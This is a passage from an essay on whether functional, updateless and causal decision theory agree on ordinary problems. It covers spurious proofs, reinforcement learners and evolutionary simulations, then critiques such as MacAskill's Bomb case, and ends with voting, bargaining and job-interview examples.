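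The difficulty is that in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent is in fact going to take a $5 bill, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski give a simple program that falls into this trap in *Embedded Agency* (2018). It searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields some amount x and taking the $10 yields some smaller amount y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The trouble arises as follows:

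1. Suppose that S has a proof and the program finds it.
2. The program then takes the $5.
3. Both halves of S are therefore true, the second because the program never takes the $10.
4. So the axioms prove that if S is provable, S is true.
5. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, axioms that prove this also prove S itself.

Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5. People call such a proof spurious, although it contains no error and its conclusion is true.

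This is an ordinary problem, and a CDT agent takes the $10. The program goes wrong because it uses logical implication where FDT and UDT need to suppose a different output. This failure shows that the lack of a theory of logical counterfactuals can matter even when the problem involves no predictor, but it isn't a counterexample to UDT as defined earlier.

Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov worked out a repair on LessWrong in 2011, known as playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing utilities, the agent checks whether its axioms prove that it will *not* produce some output. If they do, it produces that output at once. Three assumptions then guarantee the best result. The axioms prove only truths, they prove the correct utility for each output, and the agent can consult an oracle that says whether any given statement is provable. The argument is short:

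- The axioms can't prove that the agent won't output a, because it would then output a and they would have proved a falsehood.
- They therefore can't prove two different utilities for a, since together these would imply that the agent doesn't output a.
- So the only utility the agent finds for each output is the correct one, and it chooses the best output.

The assumption about correct utilities is reasonable when the world's program calculates the payoff from the agent's output alone. The choice between $5 and $10 meets this condition, and so does the umbrella problem if the program returns the expected utilities of 7.7 and 7.0. In both cases the agent chooses as CDT would. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor also meets the condition, but there the agent takes one box, while CDT takes both. The result is about doing well on fair problems, and agreement with CDT on the ordinary ones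 is a by-product.

No real program has such an oracle, and an agent with limited search time may miss proofs it needs. Perfect foresight can also be a handicap outside ordinary problems. In a game from *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10 and receive what they named if the total is at most 10. Otherwise they get nothing. One player predicts perfectly, and the other knows it. The other player can name 9, and the predictor, foreseeing this, does best by naming 1.

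Daniel Hintze ranks the theories more broadly in *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014). He says one theory dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and on some further problems too. He argues that timeless decision theory dominates both CDT and EDT, and that UDT dominates timeless decision theory. If he is right, UDT does well on every ordinary problem where CDT does. But he concentrates on dilemmas that involve predictors, so he offers little independent evidence about ordinary ones. He defines doing well as having the higher expected utility *before* entering the problem, which is how UDT evaluates policies. A causal theorist who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging would not accept that measure. Hintze also has difficulty formalizing a modern variant of the smoking lesion.

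### Agents that learn from reward

A reinforcement learner tries acts, receives rewards, and keeps a running estimate of how much reward each act leads to in each situation, without using a graph or proving anything. It usually chooses the act with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another. In a standard environment, rewards and later situations depend only on the present situation and the act. The learner then converges to the best policy if it keeps trying every act in every situation and adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate.

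Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners in environments that also respond to the learner's policy, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They proved that if the learner settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that each act it takes is the best available given that the learner is following that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the learner takes one box. Taking one box pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 10p + 5. Whatever p is, the learner finds that taking both pays 5 more, so it drifts towards always taking both and ends up with 5, whereas a learner that always took one box would get 10.

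A ratifiable policy can be worse than the best one in other ways. Suppose the learner plays against an opponent who follows the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because a learner that switched to a while the opponent kept to b would get nothing. In other problems the learner never settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will be in, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't follow that policy, so it keeps switching between the cities.

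These difficulties disappear in an ordinary environment, where the reward for each act doesn't depend on the policy. There, a policy that can't be improved by changing a single act is also the best policy overall. Ratifiable policies are therefore the same as optimal ones, and a learner that compares acts ends up with the same result as an agent that compares whole policies.

The learner appears to follow CDT in the version of Newcomb's problem above, but this depends on what the predictor predicts. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomize unpredictably, the problem becomes a standard environment. With the usual stakes and 99% accuracy, the same learner then learns to take one box, which pays more on average. This fits the results of *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*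 (2016), in which simple learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma settled on the act with the highest expected utility.

Bell and colleagues also describe how an ordinary trial can mislead. A developer might test a self-driving car by having it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may perform better. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are always careful, drivers may cut in front of them, a disadvantage the trial can't measure.

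*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites these results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Its agent keeps a range of probability distributions and plans for the least favourable one. This differs from maximizing expected utility under a single distribution, so the agent can disagree with CDT even on ordinary problems. Suppose the woman with the umbrella thinks the chance of rain could be anything from 0.05 to 0.5. Her worst-case expected utility is 7.5 if she takes the umbrella and 5 if she leaves it, so she takes it. A CDT agent who settled on a 0.15 chance of rain would expect 7.85 from taking it and 8.5 from leaving it, and so would leave it.

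### Simulated evolution

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated agents that played three games, and those that earned more utility reproduced more often.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Topper started with 10,000 agents, of which a third always cooperated, a third always defected, and a third followed FDT. The defectors stood in for CDT, which recommends defecting in a single game. Before each game, each player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, their expected payoff per game was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators. The FDT agents came to dominate the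 population.

When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defected and spread at the same rate as the CDT agents. They began to win at about 65%. A rough calculation gives nearly the same threshold. Cooperating rather than defecting raises an FDT agent's payoff by 3 if the opponent is an FDT agent that received the same signal, because the opponent then makes the same choice. Otherwise, it lowers the payoff by 3. So cooperating is better only if the probability of such an opponent exceeds one half. Once the cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, a signal with accuracy p makes that probability 2p²/(1 + p), which reaches one half at p ≈ 0.64.

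These runs come closest to a test of agreement, but the FDT agents were still meeting copies of themselves. The correlation between them was too weak to change what they did.

Topper also started one run with a large majority of CDT agents, and FDT still took over. Without mutation, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. By his account, the FDT agents began cooperating only when the two types were about equally common. Random mutation must therefore have raised the FDT share to that level, since both types defected until then.

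His second game is the transparent Newcomb problem, with 3,000 agents and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. FDT agents soon took over. He then drew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, and FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs. His formulas imply that agents gain by leaving the smaller sum behind only if it is less than (2p − 1)/p of the larger one, where p is the predictor's accuracy. For a predictor that is right 60% of the time, the limit is a third. Above the limit, FDT agents take both boxes too, and the two types do equally well.

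The third game looks more ordinary. Everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, and players earn more the closer their guess is to two thirds of the average. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. But Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when estimating the average, and he admits that this makes them "rather shallow". CDT doesn't require this. A CDT agent can't influence the others' guesses, but she can predict that agents like her will reason as she does. If the CDT agents do this, both types guess 20, which is exactly right. The gap therefore comes from the programming, not from a disagreement between the theories.

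All three games had correlated opponents or a predictor. Topper says that FDT behaves just like CDT when there is no side path, but he derives this from the graph, before running any simulation.

### Telling the theories apart from outside

Someone who watches a woman take her umbrella after every forecast of rain, and handle all her other ordinary problems equally well, can't tell whether she follows CDT, FDT or UDT. The proof about policies establishes this for agents who reason perfectly, and the formulas of Everitt and colleagues extend it to an evidential agent who conditions on her next act, as long as the act is not evidence about the hidden state. The results on learning also show that an agent can behave in the same way without following any decision theory. Topper's simulation doesn't add to this, because he built the agreement into his agents.

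If a program takes $5 when it could have had $10, an observer may suspect that it relied on a spurious proof. That mistake would be evidence of how someone had programmed it, and a well-made UDT agent would not make it.

Telling the theories apart by their behaviour requires an environment that responds to more than what the agent actually does. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) propose a battery of environments that can simulate the agent and react to what it would have done in other circumstances. They want to measure how well agents reflect on themselves, but such environments could also distinguish an agent who considers her whole policy from one who considers only her present act.

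Even then, the behaviour may not reveal the agent's own theory. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's choice. The agent uses its decision theory to choose and the overseer uses its own to score, and which theory describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation. An agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem might do so only because its overseer uses evidential decision theory.

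## Counterexamples: apparently ordinary cases where FDT gives a different answer

If the proofs of agreement are sound, FDT and CDT can disagree only on problems that violate one of the proofs' assumptions. Critics have looked for disagreements on problems that seem to satisfy all of them, and MacAskill thought he had found one in a choice between sandwiches.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes an agent choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. She used to think she preferred avocado, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, had told MacAskill that FDT is meant to maximize expected utility using the probabilities the agent held before the problem began. MacAskill objects that avocado is the better choice by those probabilities, so under FDT she would eat the sandwich she likes less.

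Demski replied that the agent is choosing a response to each thing she might learn. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she prefers avocado, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. Eating avocado whatever she learns has an expected value of 0.7, while eating whichever she turns out to prefer has a value of 1. So once she has tasted both and found that she prefers the hummus, she eats it, just as the woman who hears a forecast of rain takes her umbrella. This really is an ordinary problem, and FDT and CDT agree on it.

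### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known case is harder to answer. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict her choice, and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. It left a note explaining that it predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

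Under CDT and EDT she pays the $100. Under FDT she takes Left. If her decision function returned "Left" when she saw the bomb, the simulation would have returned it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. Before the prediction, the expected costs of the two policies are:

- Left on seeing the bomb: D divided by a trillion trillion
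- Right on seeing the bomb: almost exactly $100

Left is cheaper unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. FDT's answer depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor erred once in a thousand predictions, an FDT agent would pay the $100 whenever D was more than about $100,000.

MacAskill says this violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, because the agent knows exactly what the outcome of choosing each box would be. He regards this as the simplest kind of choice, one that doesn't even require calculating expected utility. He expects the objection that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world, and answers that one could state a similar principle for near-certainty.

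Defenders of FDT mostly accept the verdict but reject the principle. Demski compares the agent to a gambler who had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter, Vaniver, says MacAskill is like someone who calls the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022) weighs one horrible death against almost a trillion trillion cases in which the agent saves $100, and concludes that Bomb is an argument *for* FDT.

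These comparisons omit that the agent in Bomb can still take Right after she learns of her bad luck, while the gambler and the passengers can do nothing. She is more like a gambler who has lost and could leave without paying. Vaniver's own example of this kind resembles counterfactual mugging. The agent wins $2 if she calls a fair coin correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't. A good predictor pays winners only if it predicts that they would have paid if they had lost. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents on average, while one who follows Guaranteed Payoffs keeps her dollar when she loses and so never collects when she wins.

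Stuart Armstrong gives another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will rescue her only if he foresees that she will pay him once they reach town. In town, she is certain to be better off keeping her money. Armstrong doubts Guaranteed Payoffs because a traveller who follows it dies in the desert.

MacAskill can accept all this, because he favours a "global" version of CDT that evaluates dispositions as well as acts. On this view, the small expected loss from the policy "Left", judged in advance, shows that it would have been good to be someone who takes Left, but not that the agent looking at the bomb should take it.

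### What the simulation saw

The verdict depends on whether the simulated agent saw a bomb, which MacAskill doesn't specify. One commenter points out that if the simulation saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. An updateless agent would then pay the $100, as a causal agent would.

If the simulation did see a bomb, an agent who sees one can't be sure she isn't the simulation. Armstrong thinks she almost certainly is, and so should take Left. The same commenter replies that someone who cares only about her own fate would still take Right. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist once she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is the real person, Left will kill her. UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person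 in them is *her*. Some of the resistance to the FDT verdict may therefore come from a view about what to value rather than how to choose.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) rewrites the case to remove the ambiguity. Both boxes are transparent, and the prediction concerns what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. Right holds a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. An FDT agent still takes Left and burns. The essay suggests treating her as keeping a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, which it claims produces the same choices as FDT without requiring anyone to call them rational.

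*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) compares the predictor to a criminal who encrypts companies' data and demands $100, but leaves alone any company that he expects to refuse. A company known never to pay will suffer badly on the rare occasion when he wrongly expects it to pay. According to the essay, critics of FDT judge refusal by what happens on that rare occasion, while defenders judge the overall policy of refusing, and we can't settle who is right by appealing to the word "rational".

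### Present knowledge or past history

Suppose instead that a stranger tossed a coin to decide whether to put a bomb in Left. The agent looks, sees the bomb and pays $100, whichever theory she follows. Yet she knows the same things about what each box would do to her as she did in MacAskill's case. If whether a problem is ordinary depends only on what the agent now knows about her options, then both cases are as ordinary as a problem can be, and FDT departs from CDT in MacAskill's.

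Under the two conditions used in the proofs, the coin version is ordinary because the agent's policy has no influence on what she sees. In Bomb, her policy almost completely determines what she sees, which violates the condition of unaffected observations, as in the transparent Newcomb problem.

Demski defends this way of classifying problems. He thinks a decision problem should always come with a definite account of how agents come to face it, which he calls the problem's construction. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that things could have gone differently. Demski says that if MacAskill had described only the boxes and their contents, CDT and EDT would treat the problem as the same, but FDT would treat it as radically different.

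Bomb therefore doesn't refute the agreement theorem, but it shows that Yudkowsky and Soares's informal version needs to be more precise. They say the theories agree when the only events correlated with the act are those it causes. An agent who is certain that there is a bomb in Left no longer sees any correlation between the bomb and her choice. Their condition then holds by the probabilities she has when she chooses, but the theories still disagree. The condition has to refer to the probabilities she had before she looked.

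With that change, FDT also satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs in every ordinary problem. If an observation leaves the agent certain what each act would bring, the best policy is to respond to it with the act that has the highest payoff. FDT conflicts with MacAskill's principle only where the agent's policy affects something besides the act. But the agent can't tell from her options alone whether her problem is ordinary, because that also depends on who set it up and why.

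A reader of Schwarz's blog proposed a case in which the relevant history is easy to miss, and Schwarz filled in the details. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that before giving him the money, she had read Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and worked out that FDT recommends returning the $9. This amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. A CDT agent keeps the $9, since the $20 is already his. An FDT agent returns it, reasoning that this leaves him with $11, whereas he would have received only $10 if FDT recommended keeping the $9.

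The sums are small, so the complaint that Bomb frightens people into the causal answer doesn't apply here. Fred's problem is not ordinary, because what is in his wallet depends on what Alice expected FDT to recommend, but someone who overheard only Friday's conversation would think he faced an ordinary request for money.

### Procreation

Schwarz devised a case with no predictor. A woman is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that having one would make her miserable, but she would rather live miserably than never have existed. She also has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably have had none, and she would not exist. Schwarz argues that FDT therefore recommends having the child.

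Say that a childless life is worth 100 to her, life with a child 30, and never existing 0. Let p be the probability that her father decided by the same function as she does, and assume that otherwise he would have had a child anyway. Under FDT her options are worth:

- having a child: 30
- remaining childless: (1 − p) × 100

If p is above 0.7, she has the child. Under CDT she remains childless whatever p is, because nothing she does now can affect whether she was born.

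Both conditions of the proofs fail here. A side path runs from her decision function through her father's choice to her own existence, and her policy affects whether she is there to observe anything. A parent who reasoned in the same way is enough to make both conditions fail, so ordinary problems can't be described as those without predictors or deliberate copies.

Some of Schwarz's readers have tried to show that the case is impossible. One argued that the father must have had the same reason to procreate, as must his father before him, and so on back to some ancestor whose existence was not at stake. That ancestor would have chosen a happy childless life, so none of the later generations would exist. Another reader argued that the two decisions are not linked, because the father's existence depended on his own father's decision and not on the one he made himself, so his choice must have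 differed from his daughter's.

Schwarz replied that he claimed only that the child has reason to think the father faced the same choice and followed FDT, not that this is certain. This seems to avoid the regress, which arises only if everyone's father certainly followed FDT. If some people in each generation have children for other reasons, a line of FDT followers can begin with someone who only thinks it likely that her father followed FDT.

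A third reader objected that the payoffs depend on which theory the agent follows. A CDT agent can have a good childless life, whereas an FDT agent who chose to be childless would never have been born. The reader therefore thinks it is unfair to say that CDT does better. He may be right about fairness, but the verdicts still differ. His objection would also count against the favourite comparison of FDT's defenders, Newcomb's problem, where an FDT agent usually finds a full box and a CDT agent an empty one.

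The policy is harder to defend in Procreation than in Bomb. In Bomb, nearly everyone who would take Left exists and saves $100. In Procreation, the policy's only benefit is that more people come to exist. Among people who exist, those who have the child are worse off, and Schwarz says he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. The policy counts as a success only if people who were never born count as losers.

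### Accidental copies

According to the proofs, the theories agree about the umbrella if no side path leads from the woman's decision to the weather. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether such a path exists. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If it means "positive", the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours and only the notation differs. The machine is physically the same in both cases, so MacAskill concludes that which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how its inputs and outputs are interpreted.

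On many accounts of computation, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping matches its physical states to the algorithm's steps. Since there are usually many such mappings, most processes would run many algorithms at once. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm. If so, an agent who supposed that her algorithm had a different output would also have to suppose a different economy.

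Suppose that under some mapping this morning's clouds also compute the woman's decision, so that when she supposes the output is "leave the umbrella", she must also suppose less rain. If that lowers the probability of rain from 0.3 to below 0.23, leaving the umbrella becomes worth more than the 7.7 she gets from taking it. An FDT agent would then leave it and a CDT agent would take it, although nobody had predicted or deliberately copied either of them. If every mapping counts, any problem could contain a link like this. The agreement theorem would still be valid, but it might not apply to any ordinary problems.

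Armstrong replies that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that the outputs of each can be translated into those of the other. It makes no difference if a simulation answers "deux boîtes" when the agent says "two boxes". One chooses the translation relevant to the problem and ignores differences in weight or power consumption. This reply works for the calculators, where the translation is simple, but it gives no criterion for ruling out a contrived translation between a brain and an economy.

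Demski concedes more, agreeing that a good account of these links must not make the economy depend on the agent's choice. He calls this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He adds that people who explain consciousness in terms of computation also need facts about which computations are running. That need gives them a reason to look for an account, but it doesn't provide one.

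*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to do without one. Its agent starts from the act CDT recommends. She then looks for processes in the world that probably match her own way of deciding and that she could exploit. She tests for a match with ordinary methods, such as comparing computer code, trying many inputs or running randomized trials. She departs from CDT only if doing so has higher expected utility after she allows for the chance that the match isn't real. According to the essay, nobody has proposed a plausible exploitable match between a brain and the US economy.

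Under this version, the woman would leave her umbrella only if she were more than 23% confident that leaving it was correlated with a dry day. No test of the clouds would make her that confident. But this version agrees with CDT because the designer made CDT the default. The essay also accepts that agents who differ in their ability to find matches may rightly make different decisions.

MacAskill has shown that the agreement claim depends on an account of computation that nobody has supplied. He has not produced an ordinary problem on which the theories disagree, since he can't name a real mapping that creates an unwanted link. The missing account is a weak reason to doubt that the theories agree in the umbrella case, because any account on which the clouds copied the woman's thinking would be a bad one.

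### Small physical changes

MacAskill also objects that a tiny physical change could reverse FDT's recommendation. Suppose some bodily condition inclines people to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also causes the million to be in the box. Under FDT the agent takes both boxes, as she did when the predictor relied on eye colour. Now suppose the condition has its effect through another person, who checks for it and puts in the million if he finds it. MacAskill presumes that advocates of FDT would now recommend taking one box, because someone is making a prediction. He asks how much this person has to understand before the recommendation changes.

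Vaniver suggests that an FDT agent should still take both boxes, because the person is responding to a condition that the agent's decision doesn't affect. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) likewise holds that taking both is correct when the predictor doesn't run the agent's decision procedure. The same goes for a predictor who relies only on statistics about the agent's group.

MacAskill's second version avoids this reply by making the process itself gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor modelling the agent. At some stage FDT's advice must switch. Vaniver answers that decisions often switch suddenly. For example, a traveller comparing two hotels may change her mind when the price of one rises by a penny.

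But the hotels are almost equally good at the point where the traveller switches. If a process either runs the agent's algorithm or doesn't, FDT's *valuations* can jump too. Suppose that half the boxes are full and that the process is 99% accurate. Taking one box is worth $500,000 if the process just falls short of counting as running her algorithm, and $990,000 if it just qualifies.

An agent who is unsure whether the process counts can avoid the jump by averaging. If c is her probability that it does, her options are worth:

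- one box: c × $990,000 + (1 − c) × $500,000
- both boxes: c × $11,000 + (1 − c) × $501,000

These are equal when c is about 0.001. As she becomes more confident, she switches at the point where the options are equally good, as the traveller does. Demski notes that a causal agent who is unsure about the causes in her situation will switch in the same way. This answers MacAskill unless the agent knows all the physical facts and still finds that a tiny difference changes a box's value by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

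His examples are all versions of Newcomb's problem, so they can't show that the theories disagree about ordinary problems. They do show that the boundary between the two kinds of problem may be hard to see, because two problems can have the same payoffs, causal structure and probabilities and differ only in whether some process counts as computing the agent's decision.

### Spill-over between problems

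A difficulty could arise even in problems with no copies because, as Schwarz pointed out, supposing a different output in one problem may mean supposing different outputs in other problems too.

A reader of Schwarz's blog applied this to an aircraft with three identical autopilots that control it by majority vote. An FDT autopilot supposes that all three will give the same command, which seems sensible. But the autopilots make nearly the same decision many times a second. If each supposes that its function also gave the new command at every similar moment in the past, it will reason about a flight history that contradicts its instruments. The reader thought the plane would crash. Schwarz agreed that FDT could go wrong when the right act depends closely on the actual past, but wanted a simple example to confirm it.

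A woman has lived in a house for a hundred days and has always kept to the garden path. On her last morning she could save a minute, worth 1 to her, by cutting across the lawn. The lawn can survive one crossing, but twenty would kill it, which she would count as a loss of 200. A CDT agent crosses, and so does an FDT agent who assumes that her other choices stay as they were. But if supposing that she crosses today means supposing that she crossed every day, the FDT agent compares 100 × 1 − 200 = −100 with 0 and keeps to the path, even though she can see that the lawn is healthy.

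Nobody has predicted or copied this woman, and she remembers everything she has done. Her policy affects the lawn only through the acts she performs, so the problem is ordinary by the strictest definition in the proofs. If FDT involves this kind of spill-over, this case refutes the agreement claim more directly than any of the others would.

Yudkowsky and Soares's formal theory does not involve it, because their graph has a separate node for each input. The woman remembers how many days she has lived in the house, so her input this morning differs from every earlier one. When she intervenes on today's output, her outputs for other inputs stay fixed unless an arrow connects them to it. The proofs rely on those outputs staying fixed, and this gives Schwarz a definite answer as long as the graph has no such arrows.

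However, advocates of FDT may sometimes want to include links between outputs on slightly different inputs. A predictor's model of the agent is rarely exact, and two copies of the agent may sit in rooms of different colours. FDT needs these links to recommend one-boxing or cooperation in such cases. But the more readily it treats similar decisions as linked, the harder it is to explain why this morning's decision about the lawn isn't linked to yesterday's.

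Schwarz suggests supposing only that the agent is the kind of person who would choose A in this particular problem, which is less drastic than supposing a change in a mathematical function. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for thinking that a supposition about the agent alone is not enough: she would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts her real function predicts as if it behaved like the imagined one. That brings back the original difficulty. Schwarz's suggestion would preserve the lawn verdict, but FDT's advocate would still have to explain which predictions change along with the agent. For FDT to agree with CDT about the lawn and still recommend one box to someone whom a predictor has modelled only roughly, it must treat the rough model's output as depending on the agent's choice, but not the agent's own choices on other days.

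## Everyday evidence: voting, bargaining and prediction between people

FDT and CDT could agree on every ordinary problem and still disagree often, if few real problems are ordinary. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, which advocates FDT, UDT and related theories under the name "logical decision theory", says their advice is likely to be very close to CDT's in most of everyday life. But it also argues that economists should no longer teach either that voting is irrational or that a rational person takes whatever she can get in a one-off bargain.

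The term "Newcomb-like" covers more than the cases where the theories disagree. Yudkowsky, in *Newcomblike decision problems* (2016), includes cases where people with different genes behave differently. The smoking lesion is a similar case, and FDT agrees with CDT on it. So even a reliable count of Newcomb-like problems would overstate how often the two theories recommend different actions.

### Voting

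Yudkowsky thinks voting may be the most realistic Newcomb-like problem. In Arbital's example, Kang loses an election to Kodos by 50,220 votes to 50,833. A Kang supporter who stayed at home wonders what would have happened if she had voted. Under CDT, she holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, so Kang gets 50,221 votes and still loses. She would count another person's extra vote only if her own voting had caused it, perhaps by shaming a neighbour into going.

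Under FDT, she also counts the people whose decisions come from the same reasoning as hers. Suppose she and 613 other Kang supporters all stayed home because of the same reasoning. If that reasoning had led them to vote, Kang would have had 614 more votes and won by one. Arbital compares imagining that only one of them votes to imagining that 91 is prime on some occasions and not on others.

People vote before they know the margin, so judging by the final count exaggerates the difference between the theories. Suppose that, without these 614 people's votes, Kang might finish anywhere from 5,000 votes behind to 5,000 ahead, with every margin equally likely. One extra vote then has about 1 chance in 10,000 of deciding the election, and 614 votes together have about 614 in 10,000. Suppose also that voting costs each person the equivalent of $20 in time and trouble.

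- **A selfish voter.** A Kang victory is worth $1,000 to her. Under CDT her vote is worth 10 cents, so she stays at home. Under FDT it is worth $61.40, so she votes.
- **A public-spirited voter.** She counts everyone's benefits, which come to $1,000,000, and everyone's costs. Under CDT her vote is worth $100 and costs $20. Under FDT the 614 votes are worth $61,400 and cost $12,280. She votes either way.

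For the public-spirited voter, FDT multiplies the benefit and the cost by the same number, so it must reach the same verdict as CDT. Arbital's rule does this by comparing the chance of swinging the election with the cost of everyone in the group voting. Under that rule, the theories disagree only if the chance of winning doesn't grow in proportion to the number of votes, as when a voter is fairly sure that her side is a few hundred votes behind.

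It is also hard to say who belongs in the group. Arbital describes it as people with similar goals, but supporters of both candidates ask whether voting is worth their while. If 614 Kodos supporters answer by the same reasoning, they will turn out too and cancel the gain. Many other people vote out of habit or duty, so their votes don't depend on a calculation like hers. Arbital notes that real people follow neither theory, which suggests that the group may be small for a voter who reasons by FDT.

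### Dividing ten dollars

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing, and they never play again. Under CDT, a responder who cares only about money accepts $1, because it is better than nothing. A proposer who knows this offers her $1.

Yudkowsky has suggested a different policy for a responder who thinks $5 is fair. She accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a smaller offer of q dollars with probability

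p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

She therefore accepts $4 about 83% of the time. A proposer who tries to keep $6 can expect 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, slightly less than the $5 he would get from an even split. If he offers $3, she accepts about 71% of the time and he can expect $4.97. With an exponent of exactly 1, he would expect $5 from any of these offers, so the extra 0.01 makes a greedy offer worse for him than an even split. She still accepts some low offers because otherwise two people who disagreed by a cent about what was fair would get nothing.

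When the offer is $4, this policy gives her $3.32 on average, and a CDT agent who simply accepts gets $4. The FDT agent has a reason to bear the loss only if her policy affects what people offer her. Suppose, more simply, that the proposer offers $5 to anyone he expects to refuse less, and $1 to everyone else. He recognizes a real refuser with probability r, and mistakes someone who would accept anything for a refuser with probability s. The two policies are worth:

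- refuse anything below $5: 5r
- accept anything: 5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s

If he never mistakes an accepter for a refuser, refusing is better once r is above 0.2. If he can't tell them apart at all, r equals s and refusing is never better, so an FDT agent accepts the dollar, as a CDT agent does.

The 17% doesn't follow from FDT itself. Arbital concedes that nobody has derived a unique solution for two logical agents or a definition of "fair". Its logical agent rejects any offer below $9 when a CDT proposer knows exactly how the agent will respond.

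Arbital applies the game to a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, and the seller may turn down $5,300 even though accepting would leave him better off. In real haggling, however, a refusal often causes the buyer to offer more a few minutes later, so a CDT seller would refuse too.

### Reading one another

Soares's *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014) claims that most human decisions involving other people are Newcomb-like, which goes further than the voting and bargaining examples. People form impressions of each other almost at once, read facial expressions that nobody fully controls, and get to know someone before hiring them or sharing a flat with them. When Soares worked at Google, he pitched the same project differently to each team leader whose approval he needed, so each leader was judging a pitch already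 shaped by his prediction of how that leader would respond.

His clearest example is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets the job, worth $100,000, no matter how she then behaves. If she comes across as shy, acting timidly gets her nothing, and acting boldly makes the interviewer laugh at her, which is worth −$10. People who are going to be timid tend to look shy from the start.

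Under CDT, a candidate in the interview treats the first impression as settled. Acting timidly can't lose her the job if she looked confident, and it spares her the laughter if she looked shy, so she acts timidly. Under FDT, she takes into account that her first impression reflected how she was going to decide. If q is the probability that it matched what she does, her options are worth:

- bold: q × $100,000 − (1 − q) × $10
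- timid: (1 − q) × $100,000

Boldness is better if q is above 0.500025. Almost any link is enough, because being laughed at costs so little compared with the job.

But much of this link is causal. A CDT agent who thinks about the interview beforehand will resolve to be bold, because the resolution will make her look confident. The theories disagree only about a candidate who is still deciding after the interviewer has formed his impression.

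Soares himself says that many such situations give CDT no trouble, because what others know about us doesn't affect our payoffs enough to matter. In the rest, he thinks people mostly succeed by caring about reputation, honour and fairness. His title therefore claims that a certain structure is common, without claiming how often it changes what anyone should do.

### Predicting from groups and records

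Soares also says that people reveal what they will do through their habits, since a routine makes anyone predictable. But a neighbour can predict that a man will walk his dog at seven without knowing how he decides to.

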